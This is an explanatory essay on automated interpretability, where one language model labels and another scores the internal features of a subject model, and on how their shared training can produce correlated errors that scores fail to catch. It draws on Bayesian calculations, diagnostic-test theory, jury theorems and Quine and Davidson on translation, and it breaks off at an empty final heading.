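# Shared training between explainer and subject language models as a source of correlated error in feature labels

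## How one language model labels the features of another

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe in ordinary words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. Usually, one language model, the explainer, writes short labels for the internal features of another, the subject model. In a third role, a language model called the scorer tests each label by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Researchers automate this work because one subject model can have millions of features, far too many for people to examine by hand.

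The explainer and subject models have usually learned to predict the next word from much the same text, so they may categorize things in the same way and make the same mistakes. A label might then describe what the explainer's training makes likely instead of what the subject's feature responds to, and a scorer with similar training might accept it.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A neuron is a single unit within a layer and has one activation for each token, so anyone with access to the model can run a text through it and see how active a given neuron is on each token.

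Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated properties. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model encodes more properties than its activations have dimensions. A direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, can match a single property more closely than any one neuron does. For labeling, a feature is a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

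The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$$

where $f(h)$ lists how active each feature is, $g$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the attempt to rebuild $h$. In the basic version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 131,000 features per layer, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. Nothing in this training involves words.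 An SAE delivers numbered features, and somebody still has to work out what number 9,004 is about.

### Writing a label and scoring it

The procedure dates from May 2023, when a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) lay out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4, acting as the scorer, received the description without the activations and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of a set of texts.

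The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. With $s_t$ for the predicted and $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they are no better than chance.

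Most labels scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote one for each of 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that a little over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, scored at least 0.8. Scores rose slowly with larger explainers and fell sharply with larger subjects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a follow-up from the same year, applies a stricter test, which treats a label as the claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on this test.

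Later pipelines follow the same steps but mostly label SAE features instead of neurons. Paulo and colleagues recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens, chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, marked the active tokens and gave the snippets to the explainer. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, published an example of such input in a July 2024 blog post. One snippet has "over the moon" between markers and another has "till the cows come home", so a reader can quickly guess that the feature relates to idioms.

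The explainer's instructions are short. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) prints its version in full. Under those instructions, the explainer must write one or two sentences on "what concept, pattern, or behavior the feature detects", focus on what the examples have in common, and admit if the pattern is unclear. The explainer has no access to the subject model. It receives a handful of snippets and some activation strengths, so anything else in the label must come from its parametric knowledge, which is what a model knows from its weights rather than its input.

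Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Detection is cheaper because the scorer sees the label and a set of whole texts, and only has to identify which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active texts, spread over ten levels of activation strength, and 20 random inactive ones. Van der Ben and colleagues used the ten most active texts and ten random inactive ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost \$125 for detection and \$4,700 for simulation.

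Random inactive texts are good at exposing a label that is wildly wrong but poor at exposing one that is slightly off. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every active text, but it is too broad because it also covers many texts on which the feature is inactive. A random sample of web text will contain few of those, so the label can still score well. Errors from shared training, if they exist, are also likely to be slight, so random inactive texts may fail to expose them.

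The explainer is normally a larger or newer model than the subject, and the two are often related. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label features of Llama 3.1 8B, which is from the same family, and of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini to label features of two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used Gemini Flash to score all the labels. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer. Estimates of how much training text each pair shares are partly guesswork, because the makers of the commercial models do not publish their training data.

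In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to label features of Gemma-2 models. Their system writes a one-shot label and then revises it against new test texts. The one-shot label for feature 9,004 of the first layer was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", which got the topic roughly right but missed the feature's main trigger, informal French. It is hard to tell how common such misses are. A revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the explainer, but up to four revisions competed with a single original, so chance alone could produce a figure near 80 per cent.

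### Reading activations directly

A second method uses no example texts. Instead, an explainer called a verbaliser receives the subject's activations directly and describes them in words. Researchers insert the activation vector into the verbaliser where the representation of a word would normally go.

Rai and colleagues describe an early version, Patchscopes, which needs no special training. The prompt is a list of repeated items ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello") that ends in a question mark, and the researcher replaces the model's activation at the question mark with the one under study. If that activation comes from the end of the phrase "Amazon's former CEO" and the model continues with "Jeff Bezos", the researcher concludes that the activation contained the name. But the model could have recovered only the phrase from the activation and supplied the name from knowledge stored in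 its own parameters.

Trained verbalisers work better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models fine-tuned to answer arbitrary questions about activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a problem in evaluating these oracles. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text alone.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbaliser without reference descriptions of the activations. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the subject and turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$, and training adjusts both copies to minimise $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2$. The reasoning is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text,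 the text must contain much of the same information. Unmodified copies of the subject produced nonsense at first, so the researchers trained them beforehand on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The style of those summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persisted through all the later training.

Anthropic has used the method in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the explanations sometimes invent details. The method is the extreme case of shared training because the explainer and subject start from the same weights. A third model has also influenced how the explanations are worded.

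### Shared priors and two kinds of error

Any ten snippets fit many descriptions, and the explainer has to choose one. Its training makes some descriptions far more likely than others before it sees any snippets. This weighting is a prior. A shared prior is the part that two models have in common because their training overlapped. It consists of expectations about which concepts exist, which facts are true and which things belong together. A shared prior should often help. If the subject has a feature for idioms, an explainer that has the concept of an idiom will find the right label sooner than one that lacks it.

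Errors arise when the prior is wrong about the feature, or when both models are wrong about the world. To illustrate both, suppose a feature in a subject model tracks health claims that people often repeat on the web, whether true or false. It is active on "smoking causes lung cancer" and "washing your hands prevents infection", and equally active on "sugar makes children hyperactive", which is a myth. It is inactive on a well-supported but obscure finding about kidney function. The explainer receives ten of the active snippets and labels the feature "established medical facts".

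A projection error is a label that names a concept the explainer predicts but the subject's feature does not track. In this case, the label names established truth, but the feature tracks repetition. The explainer can make this error without holding a false belief. It could correctly classify the sugar claim as a myth when prompted and still label the feature "established medical facts", because confident sentences about health usually appear under that heading in its training text.

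A shared blind spot is a distinction or mistake that both the explainer and the subject miss, so no label mentions it. If both models have learned the sugar claim as true, the explainer might write the label "common health claims", which is accurate but incomplete and involves no projection. A reader couldn't learn from this label whether the subject confuses popular myths with medicine, because the explainer didn't recognize any claim in the list as a myth.

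The two errors call for different remedies. Anyone can in principle detect a projection error by testing the label on the right texts, such as obscure true findings and popular false ones. Someone can test for a shared blind spot only after learning that there is something to test, and that knowledge has to come from outside the two models.

If the scorer classifies the sugar claim as a myth, the label "established medical facts" will lead it to predict that the feature is inactive there. The prediction will fail, and the label's score will drop. If the scorer classifies the claim as a fact, it will correctly predict activity, and the wrong label will score higher. The check is not circular, because the real activations come from the subject and don't depend on the scorer. But its reliability is limited by the choice of test texts and by how the scorer interprets the label. If the inactive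 texts were football reports and computer code, the test would barely distinguish a feature for facts from one for often-repeated claims.

Labels also go wrong for reasons unrelated to shared training, such as an unrepresentative choice of example texts. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's most active texts tend to be too narrow. Errors of that kind can vary with the sample, whereas correlated labeling error recurs across features, or across a label and its check, because the models involved share a prior. An explainer that classes popular health claims as medical fact will do so for every feature that touches on health, and new snippets of the same sort will not correct this. Van der Ben and colleagues note a small version of the problem in their own experiment, where Gemini Flash both reworded the labels and scored the rewordings. The scores held fairly steady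 across wordings on most measures, but the researchers caution that part of this steadiness may come from biases common to both roles.

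## Probability: what a shared prior does to a label and to its check

One can model the explainer as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for every possible label and revises it in the light of the example texts. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples}\mid\text{label})\,P(\text{label})$$

The last factor is the explainer's prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, which is how probable these snippets would be if the label were right. A real explainer does not do this calculation, and its output need not match the result. The calculation is still useful as a model because it separates the effect of the snippets from the effect of the prior.

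### Writing the label

Suppose a feature has two possible labels, one familiar and one unusual, and the familiar one has nine times the prior probability. (The numbers in these examples are invented unless they come from a named work.) The explainer sees ten texts that fit both labels equally well. Because the likelihoods are equal, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for the familiar label, whichever label is true, and a thousand more such texts would not change them. An explainer that always chooses the most probable label will therefore mislabel every feature of this kind whose correct label is the unusual one.

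How bad this is depends on the subject model. If nine in ten such features are of the familiar kind, the explainer is right 90 per cent of the time, and no other policy would do better without better texts. If only half are, it is wrong half the time, always in the same direction.

Texts that discriminate between the labels change the odds quickly. If one text is five times as probable under the unusual label as under the familiar one, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:5, which gives the unusual label a probability of 5/14, or 0.36. A second such text makes the odds 9:25 and the probability 0.74. Even with a prior of 99 to 1, three such texts would make the unusual label the more probable one. A sample with a few discriminating texts can therefore overcome a strong prior, but the usual pipelines select texts by how active the feature is, not by how well they separate two candidate labels.

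The explainer also has to recognise when a text favours one label over the other. For the imaginary feature that responds to often-repeated health claims, the familiar label is "established medical facts" and the unusual one is "often-repeated health claims". The snippet about sugar and hyperactive children counts against the familiar label only if the explainer classes the claim as a myth. If the explainer classes it as a fact, the snippet fits both labels and the odds don't change.

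Shared training can therefore affect both the prior and the likelihood in the formula. Through the prior, it can produce a projection error, which more snippets of the right kind can correct. In the likelihood, a shared blind spot makes an informative text look neutral. Even those snippets can't correct this, because the explainer will treat each additional myth as a fact.

### Checking the label

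Now suppose the explainer's labels are right with probability 0.7. A scorer tests each one and approves it if the score clears some threshold. It approves 90 per cent of right labels and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3f}$$

Everything hangs on $f$:

| Wrong labels the scorer approves | All labels it approves | Probability that an approved label is right | Probability that a rejected label is right |
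|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A scorer's approval is good evidence that a label is correct if the scorer does not make the same mistakes as the explainer. If it shares the explainer's error and approves 70 per cent of wrong labels, its approval raises the probability that a label is correct only from 0.70 to 0.75. If it approves 90 per cent of wrong labels, the same rate as for correct ones, its verdict provides no information about whether a label is correct.

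The pass rate in the second column rises as the check gets worse. A strict scorer with $f$ at 20 per cent would also pass 90 per cent of labels if the explainer were always right, so a researcher can't tell from the pass rate alone which of the two situations holds.

Wrong labels will usually include both errors that the scorer shares and ordinary slips. If each kind makes up half of the wrong labels, and the scorer approves 90 per cent of the shared errors and 20 per cent of the ordinary slips, then an approved label is right with probability 0.79, up from 0.70 before the check. But filtering by score removes most of the ordinary slips and few of the shared errors, so the shared errors rise from half of the wrong labels to 82 per cent of those that remain.

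### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with this for decades, because they usually judge a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, works out how much such a comparison can reveal about the new test's sensitivity, the probability that an ill person tests positive, and its specificity, the probability that a healthy person tests negative.

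In one of his examples the older test, called the reference, has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. The new test agrees with it on 90 per cent of people. Half of the agreements are positive, and the new test is positive in half of the disagreements. These figures are consistent with any sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 for the new test, so they don't establish that it is 0.9. The sensitivity is 1 if the new test is perfect and every disagreement is an error by the reference. It is 0.8 if the new test repeats all of the reference's errors and adds as many of its own.

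The range shrinks if the tests have what Obradović calls a tendency to wrongly agree, meaning that when the reference errs, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to avoid it. The sensitivity then lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the apparent sensitivity of 0.9 from the comparison is the highest possible value.

His main application is a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, which researchers compared with a laboratory PCR test. Both tests use swabs, typically from the same place, and if that place has no virus, both are likely to miss the infection. Researchers then count the shared miss as a correct negative. In the study behind the antigen test's emergency authorisation, the test appeared to miss 15.4 per cent of infections. Assuming that PCR detects 90 per cent of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović puts the true figure between 20 and 23.9 per cent.

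The explainer corresponds to the new test and the scorer to the reference. Labeling has an advantage over such a study because the pipeline measures the subject's activations, whereas a doctor in the study observes the disease only through a test. This advantage disappears on any text that the scorer and the subject happen to misjudge in the same way.

Computing the bounds also requires knowing the reference's error rates, and measuring those seems to require another reference, and so on. Obradović points to ways out, such as autopsies and biopsies, which reveal the patient's condition by other means. A pipeline needs something similar, because to determine $f$ for a real scorer, someone has to verify a set of labels without relying on that scorer or on a model that shares its errors.

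### Three overlaps

"Shared training" covers three relations with different effects. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue for human opinions in *Independent opinions?*, the kind of independence that matters depends on the causal network that produces the opinions.

Shared training between explainer and subject affects which labels the explainer writes. It produces the nine-to-one prior, which helps whenever the subject really has the features that the explainer expects, as with idioms. Shared training does harm when the subject has learned something false about the world, because the explainer then tends to describe the mistake in terms that assume it is correct.

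Overlap between explainer and scorer raises $f$, the share of wrong labels that pass the scorer's check, but doesn't create wrong labels. This is partly because the two models use words in the same way. If both apply "established" loosely to anything that people commonly assert, the scorer will read the label as the explainer meant it and predict well, but a human who takes the word literally will be misled. The overlap is complete when one model plays both roles, as in *Group-SAE*.

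Overlap between scorer and subject is easier to miss. A scorer that shares the subject's prior can predict the feature's activity well even from a faulty label. For example, the health-claims feature could be tested on twenty texts. It is active on ten of them, eight popular claims that are true and two popular myths. The ten inactive texts are football reports and computer code in the easy version of the test, and true but obscure medical findings in the hard version. The scorer receives the wrong label, "established medical facts", and predicts activity on whatever it classes as a fact.

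| How the scorer classes health claims | Correct predictions, easy test | Correct predictions, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim correctly | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Popular myths as facts, the rest correctly | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Familiar claims as facts, unfamiliar ones as doubtful | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

On the easy test, the wrong label scores well with every scorer. With the best-informed scorer it loses two points on the myths, too little to suggest that the label is wrong. The hard test is better at exposing the error, because a scorer that recognises obscure findings as true will wrongly predict activity on all ten of them. But the wrong label passes even the hard test with the last scorer, which confuses familiarity with truth, the same error as in the label. Since the feature tracks familiarity, all of this scorer's predictions are correct. The right label, "often-repeated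 health claims", would also get 20 out of 20 from this scorer, so the score gives no reason to prefer one label to the other.

A score therefore depends on both the label and the scorer. If the aim is only to predict when the feature will be active, the last scorer is the best of the three, and its overlap with the subject helps. But the same overlap makes it useless for finding out whether the subject distinguishes medicine from popular myth. For that, the researcher needs the hard test and a scorer (or a person) that can tell which claims are true.

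### A second report from the same source

A natural response to a weak check is to repeat it. Bayesian philosophers of science have studied when a second report helps, and the answer depends on how an unreliable source fails.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a hypothesis, an observable consequence of it, and an instrument that reports whether the consequence holds. With probability $r$ the instrument is fully reliable. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the facts are. They prove that a second positive report about the same consequence always raises the probability of the hypothesis, whether it comes from the same instrument or from an independent one. More surprisingly, the independent instrument is the better choice only if

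$$1 - 2(1-a)(1-r) > 0$$

When $a$ and $r$ are both low, a second positive report from the same instrument supports the hypothesis more than one from a new instrument. In their example, $a$ and $r$ are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50. Two positive reports from one instrument raise it to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

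The randomiser is a poor model of shared training, so this result is not a good reason to keep using one scorer. A scorer that classes a myth as a fact will keep doing so. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, proposed treating an unreliable source as systematically biased instead, so that it errs in the same direction every time. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extend the idea to a larger family of cases. If unreliable sources are biased in this way, a second positive report from the same source about the same consequence adds nothing, because the source would repeat itself whether it was reliable or biased.

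In one of Claveau and Grenier's settings, the source has an even chance of being reliable, and a first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.66. A second positive report raises it to 0.85 if it comes from a source with independent reliability, but leaves it at 0.66 if it comes from the same source. They prove more generally that two sources whose reliability is fully independent always confirm a hypothesis more than two whose reliability is fully shared. This formal result bears most directly on labeling pipelines, though the fit is not exact. Their biased source gives positive reports regardless of the facts, whereas a scorer may share the explainer's errors about health and still be sound on idioms. To apply the result, we have to read "reliable" as reliable for the kind of feature being labeled.

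Testing a label on new kinds of text should help even with the same scorer, though it helps less if the scorer's reading of the new text is biased in the same way. The theory does allow exceptions. In another of their examples, a source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, and a first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79, but a second positive report, about a different consequence, lowers it to 0.67. The consequences in that example are rare even when the hypothesis is true, so two positives in a row start to suggest that the source is biased. This reversal is unlikely to affect feature labels, because it requires a consequence that is less likely to hold when the hypothesis is true than to be absent when it is false, and a correct label should pass nearly any fair test.

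Real pairs of language models lie somewhere between fully shared and fully independent, where the theory is less settled. Claveau and Grenier find by computation that making the sources' reliability slightly more independent can occasionally weaken the confirmation. This happens in about 2 per cent of the combinations of values they consider when both sources report on the same consequence, and in at least 12 per cent when the consequences are independent. They offer these figures as unproved conjectures. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, objects that the measure of partial independence behind such cases is inconsistent. A researcher who replaces the scorer with a model from another company makes the pair more independent by an unknown amount. This will probably help, but the proof covers only full sharing and full independence.

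### Averaging over features and over explainers

Someone who distrusts individual labels may still hope that the errors wash out over thousands of them. Whether they do depends on what the errors have in common. Suppose a researcher uses the labels of 1,000 health features to estimate what share of each feature's active texts are true, and write the error for feature $i$ as

$$e_i = c + u_i$$

where $c$ is the same for every feature and $u_i$ varies independently around zero. Say the explainer's habit of classing popular claims as facts makes every estimate 20 percentage points too high, and the independent part has a standard deviation of 30 points. Averaged over 1,000 features, the independent part shrinks to about one point. The common part is still 20. The researcher ends up with a precise estimate that is wrong.

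The usual formula for the variance of an average shows the same thing. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right)$$

The variance of the average error rate over $n$ features falls towards zero as $n$ grows if $\rho = 0$, but levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$ if $\rho$ is positive. With an error rate of 30 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, the average over 10,000 features has a standard error of about 14.5 percentage points, compared with less than half a point if the errors were independent.

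Adding explainers instead of features meets the same limit. The argument for adding them goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every juror is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. But jurors' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared causes of such correlation, including evidence, language and concepts. Explainers that learned from much the same text and read the same ten snippets share all three. The effect also appears when language models act as judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten carried as much as 3.5.

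Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replace Condorcet's assumption with a more realistic one. All jurors see one body of evidence, which points to the truth with probability $m$, and each reads it as an ideal observer would with probability $p$. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of exactly $v$ guilty votes out of $n$ is

$$m\binom{n}{v}p^v(1-p)^{n-v} + (1-m)\binom{n}{v}p^{n-v}(1-p)^v$$

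As $n$ grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches $m$. With $m = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, a single juror is right 74 per cent of the time and a very large jury close to 90 per cent. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings of the evidence, but it does not correct for evidence that misleads all of them. For a panel of explainers, the corresponding failure is a set of ten snippets that even a perfect reader would take for medical facts, perhaps because none of them is a myth.

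A shared prior is worse than a misleading sample because it also distorts how each explainer reads the evidence. Dietrich and List assume that each juror reads any given body of evidence correctly more often than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a similar assumption tends to fail for narrow kinds of task, because a judge who is competent overall can be wrong more often than right on misleading tasks. Suppose each explainer mislabels features for popular claims 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority of 11 explainers will then mislabel such a feature 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

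## Philosophy: reading one's own concepts into another mind

The Bayesian calculation starts from a list of possible labels. A label missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and no number of snippets can raise it. Where the list comes from is a separate question. Philosophers have argued about a version of it since the 1950s, first for scientists and then for translators.

### What an observer brings

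In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same sunrise. The light affects their eyes in much the same way. But Tycho believes the sun circles the earth and Kepler believes the earth turns, so Hanson argued that Tycho sees the sun climb while Kepler sees the horizon drop away. Philosophers call observation theory-laden, meaning that what observers report depends partly on the concepts they bring.

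Thomas Kuhn applied the idea to whole scientific communities in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a later essay, he lists "force", "mass" and "cell" among the words that scientists keep after a revolution, although some of them now apply to nature differently. Donald Davidson quotes this essay in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

In a labeling pipeline, the activations correspond to the light. Recording them requires no opinion about which health claims are myths, but the explainer's assumptions affect the label when it describes what the snippets have in common. Tycho and Kepler could at least discover that they disagreed, and later astronomers tested the different predictions their theories made about the stars. If the explainer and scorer share the same assumptions, no disagreement between them will prompt such a test.

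### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how far observable evidence determines what someone means. He imagined a linguist working without an interpreter to translate the language of a people who had had no previous contact with outsiders. The linguist can observe only the speakers' behavior and what happens around them.

A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Collecting more remarks of this kind isn't enough. If the language has separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", a speaker who volunteers one of them never reveals whether another would have done as well. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in situations chosen to separate the guesses, and note whether the speaker agrees. (Even recognising a yes takes some guesswork.)

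In this way, the linguist can estimate the sentence's stimulus meaning, which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree with it and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have nearly the same stimulus meaning.

The word "gavagai" could still refer to rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, attached parts of rabbits, or rabbithood in general. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage and a rabbit part, so the speaker would agree on the same occasions whichever meaning the word had. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at one of these means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after working out how the language expresses "the same".

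To get further, the linguist divides utterances into recurring parts and matches these parts to English words. Quine calls the matches analytical hypotheses. If the linguist translates some expression as "are the same", the speaker's answers will suggest that gavagais are rabbits. If the linguist translates it as "are stages of the same animal", the same answers will suggest that they are rabbit stages. The linguist can keep either translation consistent with everything the speakers say or would say by adjusting other dictionary entries. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still contradict each other. He held that there is no fact about which manual is right, not only that the linguist could never discover it.

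A fluent translation manual is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Most of its translations rest on analytical hypotheses alone, with no independent check, so errors in them wouldn't show. The linguist finds nouns, plurals and identity in the language by projecting English habits onto it. The manual might succeed because the speakers really have a similar outlook to ours, or because the linguist has been thorough in "reading our own provincial modes into the native's speech", and Quine wasn't sure that it even made sense to ask which.

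### How much of this applies to a feature

The texts on which a feature is active, and those on which it is not, are a close analogue of stimulus meaning. Researchers can establish these much more easily than the linguist can, because they can run any text and read the activity directly, without guessing which responses mean yes. Quine also deliberately leaves the speaker's neural wiring out of the linguist's inquiry, because the linguist is studying shared public usage, whereas someone labeling features wants to understand the wiring.

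The choice between "established medical facts" and "often-repeated health claims" is therefore an ordinary empirical question, and a text such as the obscure kidney finding can help settle it. For Quine, too, the translation of the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" is a real hypothesis that evidence can support or refute. Projection errors don't depend on his more radical thesis.

They look much more like his passing remark about practice. A real linguist, he writes, would hear "Gavagai" once, try a couple of situations to rule out "white" and "animal", and settle on "Rabbit". The linguist chooses "Rabbit" mainly because he expects any people in rabbit country to have a short expression for rabbits. An explainer relies on its prior in the same way, and in the standard pipeline it can't choose situations to try.

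Shared background knowledge complicates the linguist's job further. Quine imagines a fly that lives near rabbits. Speakers who know this say yes to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly near a vague movement in the grass. The linguist, who has never heard of the fly, attributes their answer to interference. Features can respond to such cues as well. Suppose a feature for medical writing is also active on a certain style of citation. An explainer that doesn't know the style may dismiss those snippets as noise. An explainer that knows it will see the connection, but might take it for granted and label the feature "medical research", leaving out the citation style.

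The radical thesis matters when a reader treats a label as a description of what the model represents, not just a prediction of when the feature is active. "Rabbit" and "rabbit stage" predict the same activity on every text. Researchers can also change a feature's activation and observe the effect on the output, which gives them evidence that the linguist never has. But someone has to describe that effect in words, and no evidence of either kind can distinguish between two descriptions that fit every input and every effect. Quine considered a related objection, that a bilingual speaker's brain settles which translation is right. He granted that a bilingual's nerves may embody one scheme of translation, but replied that another bilingual could embody an incompatible scheme and speak both languages just as well.

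That reply applies fairly strongly to the verbalisers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which learn by turning activations into text and back. Suppose the network that writes the text swapped the words "cat" and "dog", and the network that reads the text swapped them back. The reconstruction error would be the same. The words are tied to ordinary English by starting from a model that already used English and by the early training on another model's summaries. The shared prior makes the output readable, but a low reconstruction error can't show that the words have kept their usual meanings.

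### Charity

Davidson adopted Quine's method but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. His approach, set out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), starts from a problem of circularity. An observer can see only whether people accept a sentence as true, which depends on both what they mean by it and what they believe. The observer therefore can't work out either one without already knowing the other.

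In his example, a ketch sails by and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the smaller mast's position, or may use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the companion had a good view, the second explanation is more plausible.

In this case the listener already knows most of what the companion means and believes, whereas an interpreter of an unknown language knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the solution as holding belief constant and then solving for meaning. Under this principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and looks for translations that make their sentences come out true. Davidson argued that interpreters must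 adopt the principle because they can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement. They could therefore never be in a position to judge that somebody's concepts were radically different from their own.

If the argument carries over, an explainer could not label the subject's features at all without some shared prior, even though that prior is also a source of error in the labels.

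The argument applies only partly to feature labels. Researchers can measure a feature's activity without attributing any belief to the model, because the activity isn't a sentence that somebody holds true. A simple statistical classifier could learn to predict the activity without describing it in words. The explainer needs common ground with the subject model only when the pattern has to be put into words, and even then it only has to treat the same texts as similar, which requires less than agreement about the world.

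Quine argues that a child can learn the word "red" from examples only if red things already seem alike to the child. Otherwise, praise for saying "red" in front of a dozen red things would make the child no more likely to say it of a thirteenth than of something blue. Labeling a feature similarly requires the explainer to share the subject's sense of similarity, but not its false beliefs. An explainer that groups health claims as the subject does can label the feature correctly while knowing that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive. Experiments would have to show whether training on web text can produce this shared sense of similarity without also producing shared false beliefs.

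The yawl problem also arises in the health example. A feature active on the sugar myth might track what the subject takes to be medical fact, in which case the subject has a false belief about sugar. It might instead track what people often say, in which case its activity on the myth involves no mistake. Davidson held that, for human speakers, no general principle or evidence can force a choice between a difference in belief and a difference in concept.

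Relevant evidence is often available for a model. If the subject answers questions about the obscure kidney finding correctly but the feature is inactive on it, the feature isn't tracking everything the subject takes to be medical fact. But a subject might believe exactly the health claims it has often read, in which case the two descriptions fit the same texts and Davidson's problem remains.

Davidson also thought it meaningless to worry that charity might lead to massive error, since there are no mistakes to identify until a systematic interpretation is in place. His argument concerns the interpretation as a whole and is compatible with shared blind spots. Of 10,000 labels, 9,900 could be right and the other hundred could all describe popular health myths as facts. An interpreter who assumes that speakers are mostly right is least likely to notice a false belief that the interpreter shares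 with them.

### Why two models might agree

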